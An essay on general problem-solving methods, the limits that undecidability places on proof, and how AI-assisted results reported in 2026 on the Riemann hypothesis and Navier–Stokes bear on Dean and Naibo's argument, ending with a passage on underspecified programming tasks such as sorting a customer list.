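A program could solve the puzzle by trying everything, since three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have about 59 million. For his master's thesis, Chapman devised a planning algorithm that leaves the order of the steps open until a conflict forces a choice, and always finds a plan if there is one. He also proved this kind of planning NP-complete, and concludes on Meaningness that no efficient solution is possible, which follows only if P ≠ NP. He argues that people manage anyway because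 they arrange their lives and surroundings so that they rarely need to solve such problems. This resembles Vardi's explanation of why most real programs are easy to analyze.

The General Problem Solver was general in that it could apply the same procedure to logic exercises and puzzles. But for each new kind of problem, a person had to do much of the hard work by specifying the objects, the available operations, and the differences each operation could reduce.

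### Teaching people to solve problems

If people have a general method for solving problems, teaching it should make them better at problems they haven't practiced. But Schoenfeld recounts that Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found little such transfer in 1901, and that Thorndike later argued that good reasoners choose to study mathematics rather than becoming good reasoners by studying it.

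Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested a few of Polya's heuristics on seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley. All seven worked through the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also learned five named strategies and saw where each solution used one. The strategies were to draw a diagram, to look for a pattern if the problem contains a whole number n, to argue by contradiction, to try a similar problem with fewer variables, and to set subgoals. Before and after the practice, each student spent up to 20 minutes on each of five test problems.

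| Group | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the strategies | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 4, 2 |
| Not taught them | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

One of the final problems was to prove that

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16

for positive numbers. Two of the untaught students plunged into algebra and got nowhere. But the left side is a product of four similar pieces, and it is enough to prove that (x² + 1)/x is at least 2. This is true because (x − 1)² is never negative, so x² + 1 is at least 2x. Multiplying the four pieces gives 16. Three of the four taught students found this proof or something close to it, by trying fewer variables. The third untaught student had worked out the strategy from the practice problems and almost finished.

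The four taught students gained 3, 2, 2 and 2 problems, and the three others gained 0, 1 and −1. Schoenfeld writes that all four taught students outscored all three others, and that the probability of this happening by chance is 1/35. The first claim is true of the improvements but not of the final scores, since two students in each group solved two problems.

The taught group also had the list of strategies in front of them during the final test, and every five minutes a recording reminded them to look at it. One student who knew the fewer-variables strategy ignored it until the reminder came. Schoenfeld concludes that knowing a strategy doesn't guarantee that someone will use it. The experiment gives some evidence that heuristics help people who remember to apply them, but it doesn't show that the students would have done better without the list and the reminders.

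The results also differed by strategy. All four taught students solved a problem about the number of subsets of a set with n elements, and none of the others did. The letter n was the cue to try small values. Sets with one, two and three elements have 2, 4 and 8 subsets, which suggests 2ⁿ. None of the untaught students tried this, although they could later recite some of the practice problems almost word for word. Training in subgoals had no clear effect, and Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" was only a convenient label for many different skills. In a later German experiment with 28 student teachers, those who learned five strategies and practiced problems did significantly better than those who only practiced.

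Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010), in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, argue that efforts like these are misguided. Their main evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces correctly, and weekend players about 30%. William Chase and Herbert Simon later repeated the test and added boards with randomly placed pieces. Masters did no better than weekend players on the random boards. Sweller and his colleagues conclude that masters win because they have memorized tens of thousands of positions and the best moves in each, and that mathematical skill works the same way. They recommend that beginners study worked examples, which many randomized experiments support, and say that no comparable body of experiments shows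 that teaching general strategies improves problem solving.

The random boards are good evidence that masters rely on knowledge of chess and do not simply have better memories. But a memory test can't show that masters have no useful general strategies, because it doesn't test for any. The experiments on worked examples mostly concern students learning to solve familiar types of problem. Someone working on an open conjecture has no worked example of it to study. Sweller and colleagues also accept that people have at least one general strategy for unfamiliar problems, means–ends analysis, but think teaching it is pointless because everyone already uses it.

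*Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning* (Hake, 2010) quotes a reply in which Schoenfeld called their target a "straw man". The techniques are for solving *mathematical* problems, so teaching them is not an alternative to teaching mathematics. This fairly describes what Schoenfeld taught in his 1979 experiment. "If you see an n, try small values" is useful in many parts of mathematics but not for choosing a job. The strategies that worked best in the experiment included cues for when to use them, while "set subgoals", which applies to almost anything, had no clear effect. Seven students are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that rules of thumb become less helpful as they become more general.

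### Techniques for every domain

Others are more optimistic about very general advice. Greenberg (2024), in *Problem-Solving Techniques That Work For All Types of Challenges*, lists 26 techniques for business, personal life and mathematics. Some are close to Polya's, such as breaking a problem into parts or solving a simpler version first. Others include asking an expert, hiring someone, taking a walk, and trying to prove that the problem is impossible. Greenberg says that at least one will probably help with a given problem, and illustrates most with hypothetical examples.

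The examples show how each technique might help, but not how often it does. Some of the techniques also conflict. "Simplifying" means trying an easier special case of the problem, while "generalizing" means trying a broader version. Both can be good advice, but the list gives no way to tell which is right for a given problem. Two more techniques, "refocusing" and "sidestepping", involve working on a different problem instead. This is often sensible in business, but it won't produce a proof of a specific statement such as Goldbach's conjecture.

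The philosopher and programmer Wei Dai posted a similar list, *Tips and Tricks for Answering Hard Questions* (Dai, 2010), on the forum LessWrong. When a commenter asked which of the tips had helped with real problems, Dai named several that fitted in retrospect, but had not had the list at the time and did not know how much consciously applying it would have helped. Most lists of this kind have the same weakness, because they describe what successful solvers did, and unsuccessful solvers may have done the same things.

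Chapman writes on Meaningness that "There is no general method", and that finding a good way to formulate a problem is often most of the work. His example, from drug research, is predicting whether a molecule will fit into a slot in a protein. Chemists usually described molecules by which atoms are joined to which, but the fit depends on the shape of the surface. Another group divided space into small cubes and recorded which ones each molecule filled. Most of those cubes are outside the molecule or deep inside it, so they give no information about its surface. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of a set of fixed points to the nearest part of the surface. The predictions worked dramatically better with that description.

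Reformulation can matter just as much in pure mathematics. A search for three cubes that add up to 4 runs forever, but the question becomes easy once someone thinks of looking at remainders after division by 9. Goldbach's conjecture, however, has had a clear formulation since 1742 and remains unproved. A better formulation may exist, but finding it could be as hard as finding the proof. Chapman's evidence also comes from his own projects, which he says he chose because they came easily to mind.

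Chapman and Greenberg disagree less than their slogans suggest. Like Greenberg, Chapman recommends solving a simplified version first and working through specific examples. Chapman (2024), in *Meta-rational practices*, says there can be no technical manual for choosing and adapting methods, but that many approaches of intermediate generality often work. He denies that a reliable procedure exists, and Greenberg doesn't claim to have one. Their lists are more like ingredients for a method that usually works, though how well it works depends on the problems and on who is using it. Chapman says he solved the planning problem partly because he happened to have taken logic courses that earlier researchers probably had not. A checklist could not have given them that knowledge.

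### What to do when stuck

In *NP-hard advice questions* (2024), the mathematics-olympiad coach Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, argues that some requests for advice cannot have a complete answer. His examples include "What should I do on a problem when I am stuck?", "How can I tell if I'm making progress?" and how to tell whether a conjecture is true. Chen argues that an algorithm that always answered these questions correctly would give us a recipe for solving mathematics problems in general. No such recipe exists, so the algorithm does not exist either.

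Whether this argument works depends on what the recipe has to achieve. One infallible answer to "What should I do when I am stuck?" is "Check the next text in the list of all possible proofs". This advice would eventually solve every olympiad problem, since they all have solutions, but it is too slow to help a contestant who has four and a half hours. If the recipe only has to find a proof when one exists, however long that takes, Chen's premise is false.

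An infallible way to tell whether any conjecture is true would be a decision method, and the theorems of the 1930s rule that out for conjectures about whole numbers. Chen's argument works as he intends there, but not in every branch of mathematics. He also asks which points or lines to add to a diagram in a geometry problem. For much of Euclidean geometry the answer could be "None", because Tarski's decision method works with coordinates and needs no additions to the diagram. Commenting on Dai's list, Hal Finney described solving geometry problems on tests in roughly this way, with "no real insight" and a lot of algebra. But the general method can be far too slow, so a contestant may still need to find helpful points or lines to add.

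The question about progress shows why Chen chose the name "NP-hard". Suppose we could always tell quickly whether an unfinished proof can still be completed within 1,000 symbols. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, we could then write the proof one symbol at a time, trying each symbol in turn and keeping one that still allows the proof to be completed. This takes at most 64,000 checks, compared with about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ texts in a blind search. So a fast and perfect sense of progress would let us quickly find short proofs, which was the subject of Gödel's letter to von Neumann. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can provide this sense of progress for proofs of every length.

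Signs of progress can be misleading. Polya compares them to the birds that Columbus's sailors took for a sign of land. The sailors were disappointed several times before they found it. Polya once gave up on an approach because there were no such signs, and someone else followed it a little further and made an important discovery.

Advice that is usually right can still be useful. Suppose that solving a problem takes five decisions, each with ten options, and that only one of the 100,000 combinations works. A rule of thumb that discards half of the options at each decision leaves 3,125 combinations, which is 32 times fewer. If the rule has a one in ten chance of discarding the right option at each decision, independently of the others, the solution will be among those 3,125 about 59% of the time. The rule would often fail, but most people would be glad to have it. Chen himself says that rules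 of thumb can work some of the time and that practice improves a solver's instincts. He advises asking about particular problems, such as how one could have thought of the extra points in a given olympiad solution.

### Whether people exceed every algorithm

Perhaps people can't write down their method because it isn't an algorithm. The logician Emil Post came to a similar conclusion in a 1944 paper on problems without a decision method, writing that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

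Post's argument resembles the one about sound testers. Given any program that lists only programs that run forever on their own text, we can write another program that runs forever on its own text but is missing from the list.

This shows that no fixed set of rules can complete the list. But the step beyond the rules is short and mechanical, and a computer can take it as easily as Post could. As with Ewert's argument about halting detectors, the hard part is knowing that the original list contains no mistakes. The theorem doesn't show that people can always know this.

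Gödel put the matter more cautiously in a 1951 lecture. Suppose that a program could list exactly the statements about whole numbers that human mathematicians could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem for equations, some Diophantine equation has no solution, but the statement that it has none is not on the list, so no human could ever prove it. Therefore either no program matches the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people could never solve. This is known as *Gödel's disjunction*, and both halves could be true. Gödel believed that people surpass every machine, but did not claim to have proved it.

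The disjunction is about idealized mathematicians who make no mistakes and never run out of time. Real people will write only finitely many proofs, and a program could print all of them from a table.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that people surpass every machine in a paper published in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

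1. Suppose that an algorithm F produces exactly the statements about whole numbers that a mathematician could ever prove.
2. If F is consistent, then a certain statement G is true, but F never produces it.
3. The mathematician can know that F is consistent.
4. So the mathematician can prove G, which F never produces. This contradicts the first step, so no such F exists.

The first step is the assumption that Lucas and Penrose want to refute, and it uses the same idealization as Gödel's disjunction. The second is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies if F includes a modest amount of arithmetic. The fourth follows from the others, so the argument depends on whether the mathematician can know that F is consistent.

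Hilary Putnam had already found the difficulty in 1960, in reply to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. The mathematician can certainly prove "if F is consistent, then G is true", but F can prove that too. The mathematician gets further than F only by also knowing that F is consistent, which F cannot prove if it is consistent. If the mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to F, the mathematician couldn't prove F's consistency either. So the argument assumes from the start that people can do something F cannot.

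There are good reasons to doubt that people know their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few principles of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that those principles contradict one another. Lucas argued that people correct their mistakes when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove everything. But we can program a machine to withdraw an assumption that leads to a contradiction, so this ability doesn't distinguish people from machines. Correcting mistakes also doesn't show that what remains is consistent.

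The mathematician would also have to recognize F. Someone might trust their own reasoning completely and still be unable to tell whether a billion-line program is consistent, even if that program described their own reasoning. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we cannot know which ones. Gödel likewise accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, even if nobody could ever prove that it was equivalent.

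Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty in 1994. In his newer argument, mathematicians only have to know that their own reasoning never leads to false conclusions, and then consider what would follow if they were F. They don't have to inspect F. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this kind of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. A similar contradiction arises if a mathematician, Ann, is certain that she is never certain of anything false, and considers the sentence "Ann will never be certain that this sentence is true". If she became certain of it, it would be false, which she has ruled out. So she concludes that she never will be certain of it. But that is what the sentence says, so she is now certain of it after all. To avoid the contradiction, Ann has to give up her certainty that she is never wrong, and Penrose's argument depends on that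 certainty.

In 1962, C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make them better at mathematics than Lucas.

These replies show that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out people being equivalent to algorithms, but they don't prove that people are. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not provide a general method. For any given F, a mathematician could recognize the truth of a statement constructed so that F can't prove it, but that wouldn't help decide whether three cubes can add up to 114. An ability that no algorithm can match would also have to rely on insight at some point, whereas a person can follow a method, in the sense Hilbert's question requires, without any insight.

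## Whether AI's mathematical results refute the argument from undecidability

The theorems of the 1930s apply to machines, whatever the truth about human minds. Dean and Naibo infer from them that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers, as it is for people. When they wrote their 2024 paper, they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had settled. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had helped settle two of their examples of open questions, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

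### The three premises

Dean and Naibo's argument runs as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the difficulty of finding them is roughly the difficulty of the general problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms.
2. For most of the axioms that mathematicians might use, this general problem has very high complexity.
3. If a problem has very high complexity, no computer that we can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary instances of it.

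They conclude that AI will not radically change the fact that settling significant open questions is inherently difficult.

The claim about high complexity rests on the undecidability theorems and, for weaker theories, on Fischer and Rabin's bounds. In propositional logic, a polynomial-time method for deciding which formulas are provable would show that P = NP.

The premise about computers still holds for the hardware AI runs on, which does many calculations at once. A chip has a fixed number of units, so one that does 10,000 calculations at once is at most 10,000 times faster than one that does them singly. Since a truth table doubles in length with each new letter, that speedup is enough for about thirteen more letters. A machine that could keep doubling its number of processors would get through exponentially many cases quickly, but nobody knows how to build one.

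Dean and Naibo respond to the objection that provability from axioms is the wrong thing to measure because mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They reply that finding the informal argument is usually the hard part, and that turning it into a formal proof is laborious but mostly routine. If mathematicians care about what is true rather than what certain axioms prove, the conclusion is only stronger, because deciding which statements about whole numbers are true is much harder than deciding which are provable.

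### What computers had proved by 2025

In their 2025 summary, Dean and Naibo supported the argument by observing that none of the open questions computers had settled so far was significant. This seemed to reflect limits on the methods and the hardware. Most of the successes came from variants of brute-force search, and the statements were of a simple kind that a single example can confirm.

They examined three cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", which had been an open question since the 1930s. A mathematician had already shown that deriving one extra fact from the equations would be enough, and the program searched until it found a derivation. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to produce a 200-terabyte proof that however we color the whole numbers up to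 7,825 red and blue, some three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². In work published in 2024, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to write programs that build large *cap sets*, sets of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, one of these sets was larger than any that mathematicians had found.

Such statements are Σ₁ in the arithmetical hierarchy, so if one is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it. Goldbach's conjecture is Π₁, and checking more even numbers never proves it. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of this kind that a computer had settled, and this did not surprise them.

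The Riemann hypothesis is also Π₁, although mathematicians usually state it in terms of complex numbers. Dean and Naibo point to an elementary version by Jeffrey Lagarias. Let Hₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n greater than 1, the divisors of n add up to less than

Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. A single number whose divisors add up to more than its limit would refute the hypothesis, but checking a finite list of numbers can't prove it.

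Dean and Naibo noticed a gap in this reasoning themselves. "Some proof from these axioms establishes the Riemann hypothesis" is a Σ₁ statement, because one proof is enough to confirm it. They therefore granted that nothing in principle ruled out news the next day that a more or less brute-force system had answered a question of this rank. The concession is serious because a machine that searches for proofs can prove a Π₁ statement, even though one that tests numbers one by one cannot.

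### A counterexample and a better bound

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps defined by polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which reverses it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In this example, it is 1. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

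By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In one respect the result fits Dean and Naibo's pattern, because one example settles the question. Anyone can calculate the determinant and then check that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. In principle, Tarski's decision method could check each number of variables and each degree in turn for a counterexample, so a long enough search was bound to find one.

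But the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that although the example is extremely quick to verify, brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A statement that brute force could confirm in principle may therefore still require a good idea. The Jacobian conjecture is also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, one of the lists that Dean and Naibo use to decide which questions are significant.

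In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is about the *zeros* of the Riemann zeta function, the points in the complex plane where the function equals zero. Some of the zeros are well understood. The others determine how the primes are distributed, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%.

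Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and this time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". The second attempt did not prove the hypothesis either, but it led to the better bound. The 650 failures were attempts at the hypothesis, so they do not show how many attempts the bound required.

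Claude relied heavily on human work. Hugh Montgomery assumed that the hypothesis is true when he introduced his techniques in 1973, but several mathematicians had recently found a way to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Roughly, zeros on the line and off it contribute to the same algebraic expression with opposite signs, and Claude's main step was to treat both kinds together.

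The new bound concerns a proportion of infinitely many zeros, so no finite list of zeros could confirm it. It was already an exception to the rule that automated methods settle only Σ₁ statements. At the time, hardly anyone took it as a sign that the hypothesis itself was about to be solved. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

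### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, treating a fluid as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven *Millennium Prize Problems*. One was to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can.

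According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Since nobody knew which answer was right, some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it need not.

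The agents first solved an easier version of the problem, for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, or friction within the fluid. This took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

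The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion *tokens*, the short chunks of text that language models write. This was not brute force, because a blind search would have achieved almost nothing with that much text. If a token averages four characters, the agents wrote about 500 billion characters. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, that is only enough to write out every text of up to six symbols.

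But the agents started from an existing strategy, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The two constructed a singularity out of infinitely many layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer adds small, rapid ripples to the flow, which the slower motion already there amplifies exponentially. The ripples come to dominate the flow just in time for the next layer to repeat the process. The construction needs an outside force acting on the fluid, and the prize problem requires that force to be smooth. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's version, the force was smooth for each layer but became rough when they added all the layers together, so the remaining task was to keep the total force smooth.

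Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just done this for the Euler equations with AI's help. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by very different means, although its Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI also denies having seen their work before they released it. Whoever is right, people had already worked out much of the strategy, and the agents supplied the missing step.

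Dean and Naibo's remark about single examples only partly applies here. The theorem states that a certain kind of flow exists, so one example is enough to prove it. But a flow has a value at infinitely many points and times, so no program can test a candidate by checking them all. Someone has to prove that the candidate satisfies the equations everywhere and that its speed becomes infinite.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, again with a Lean proof, in which the singularity develops without an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy as one of the expected routes. The strategy is to find, by computer, an approximate solution that repeats its shape on smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. This brings the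 problem nearer to a finite calculation, but only because mathematicians had a theory of when an approximate solution is good enough.

### Four thousand problems

Reports of famous successes do not show how often AI fails, but OpenAI's next large release gives a better idea. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch, they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, and the rate for complete solutions is lower.

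Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports 706 significant results, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 from Quanta Magazine. The counts differ presumably because some people count manuscripts and others count problems. Torres also notes that in mid-November many of the results had not yet gone through all the tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends for AI-written Lean proofs.

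A success rate of 9% is remarkable for a list of open research problems. The rate depends on which problems the company chose and how much effort the model spent on each, so it does not apply to mathematics in general. The 91% that the model did not solve are not necessarily much harder. One prompt is a weak test, since the model may solve a problem on a later attempt.

The undecidability theorems are consistent with any success rate on a finite list of problems, from zero to 100%.

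### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes result. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Claude's 650 ideas had failed in the summer, and OpenAI's agents had not solved the problem in September, although the company had soon moved them to Navier–Stokes.

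Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams suggests that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written proof checkers accepted it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results they rely on.

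In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they found the proof. The argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov about *function fields*, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers and a version of the Riemann hypothesis has long been a theorem. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations have few solutions. His idea was to construct a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted this way, so there are at most D/m solutions. If D is 1,000 and m is 50, there are at most 20.

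This is hard to imitate with whole numbers. We can find out whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by taking its derivative, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude toward a similar situation for the actual problem. Claude then proposed replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain has about √X steps, so a sum up to a million takes about a thousand steps. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

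This is very different from the brute force Dean and Naibo described. They had contrasted automated successes with the ways people usually settle old questions, such as reasoning by analogy, borrowing concepts from seemingly unrelated subjects and developing abstract theories. Alpöge and Claude started from an analogy with function fields and used concepts from far outside the elementary theory of primes. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work on the *Langlands program*, a vast network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetric functions. Dean and Naibo had given this program as a prime example of conceptual mathematics, in contrast to what computers had achieved.

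The proof does resemble the earlier successes in being too long for anyone to take in. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used several AI models to help write a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the proof enormously, and a shorter version followed within days. But the length of a proof is weak evidence of how it was found, because a blind search can find a short proof and people sometimes write extremely long ones.

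Dean and Naibo might reply that the search was still brute force in a broader sense. They hold that a search can count as brute force even if it does not try candidates in a naive order, as long as a general-purpose system determines the order instead of the mathematics in question. They included searches guided by a language model trained on general data, as in the work on cap sets. Claude is a general-purpose system too, but so is a human brain. If every search by such a system counts as brute force, the term no longer distinguishes what computers do from what mathematicians do.

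### Where the argument breaks down

The results of 2026 do not affect the undecidability theorems. No algorithm decides which statements follow from the axioms of set theory, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles only one instance of that problem. The results also do not affect the claim that no computer can decide arbitrary instances in practice. If the argument has failed, the faulty premise must be the one connecting provability in general with the questions mathematicians ask.

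Part of that premise is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, but some mathematicians might now emphasize understanding more. Tao listed the three results that Alpöge announced on 20 November in order of how well people had "digested" them, with a readable proof about the Euler equations first and the Riemann hypothesis last. A mathematician who wants to know *why* the hypothesis is true does not yet have much of an answer. But Dean and Naibo's conclusion is about settling whether open conjectures are true, so emphasizing understanding cannot defend it.

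The argument from undecidability is weakest in assuming that the questions people choose are about as hard as the general problem. Mathematicians tend to choose questions that connect with existing theory and on which they can make some progress, rather than picking at random from the formulas about arbitrary programs that the undecidability proofs use. The chosen questions could be just as hard, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

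In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster's description of the Navier–Stokes result as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Dean and Naibo had argued that proofs are different from board games, because a decision method for provability would also solve the halting problem and every other semidecidable problem. They presumed that the tasks AI had already mastered were not universal in this way. But in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is universal for the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Every perfect chess program therefore takes exponential time on some positions as the board grows. Deep Blue could still beat Kasparov because people play on a board of 64 squares, and the positions in the proof hardly resemble those in real games.

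The comparison with chess is inexact because a chessboard has a fixed size, whereas mathematicians can always go on to longer and stranger questions. A program can also beat a champion without playing perfectly, while a proof has to be completely correct. Still, chess shows that even when a task is intractable in general, computers can do it better than people in the cases people care about.

Dean and Naibo saw that the argument was vulnerable here. They call the issue one of "considerable import" and add that it would be highly relevant if automated techniques had already resolved a longstanding open question. A logician who commented on their summary raised a similar objection. The logician agreed that computational complexity would keep AI from having godlike abilities, but did not see why it would stop machines from becoming much faster than people at finding proofs, since people also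 search for ideas partly by brute force.

The argument cannot be defended by pointing out how much people contributed to these results. Alpöge is an expert who worked with Claude for months, the Navier–Stokes agents built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and the October results, which needed the least guidance, were mostly about less famous questions. This is a good reason not to describe the Riemann proof as fully automatic. But Dean and Naibo hold that finding proofs is hard for *any* computational system, and for people for the same reason. If the complexity of provability in general measured how hard the Riemann hypothesis was, adding one mathematician to the machine would not have made much difference.

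The argument could also be defended on the grounds that the questions were difficult, but its conclusion was that AI would not *radically alter* the difficulty of settling significant questions, and AI seems to have done so. The questions were hard. The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved for 167 years, and Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes result at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. People had also solved very hard problems before, so a few more solutions would not show that such problems are easy. But between 2000 and August 2026, mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium problems, the Poincaré conjecture, and AI systems and the people working with them then solved two in eleven weeks.

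The sample is small, and laboratories have more reason to announce successes than failures, so AI may have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that this explanation is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a test. Dean and Naibo had also named it.

Forecasts that did not rely on undecidability theorems were no better at judging the difficulty. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that a group of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. People cannot reliably tell how hard an open question is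 until someone has answered it. This is also a reason for caution about the questions on Dean and Naibo's list that were still open in early December, including Goldbach's conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and P versus NP.

A weaker version of their conclusion is true. They point out that mathematicians can keep adding open questions forever, and Gödel's theorem guarantees that any sound system whose proofs a program can check will leave some of them unanswered. So however good AI becomes, there will always be questions it cannot settle. But their summary made a stronger claim, that the questions mathematicians have long considered important would remain hard for machines. Supporting that claim would require evidence about those questions, such as a proof that Goldbach's conjecture has no short proof.

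## Automated programming when the task is not fully stated

The Riemann hypothesis is stated exactly, although nobody has proved it. Programmers usually start with a less exact statement of the problem. Someone might ask them to "sort the customer list" without writing down exactly what the program has to do. Even a perfect method for turning specifications into programs would need a specification to work from. Several well-known writers on programming have seen the lack of an exact specification as the main obstacle to automating programming.

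The objection does not depend on the undecidability theorems. Kim's result on the difficulty of synthesis, for example, concerns specifications that somebody has already written.

### Sorting the customer list

Sorting is one of the best understood tasks in computing, and its usual specification is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. But a programmer with an actual customer list still has to decide:

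- which column to sort by, such as name, customer number or date of last order
- whether the newest or the oldest order comes first
- whether "van den Berg" belongs under V or B, and "Åberg" under A, as in English, or after Z, as in Swedish
- whether customer 10 comes before customer 9, as it does when a program compares numbers as text
- where to put customers with no name on file
- how to order two customers with the same name
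- whether to merge duplicate entries
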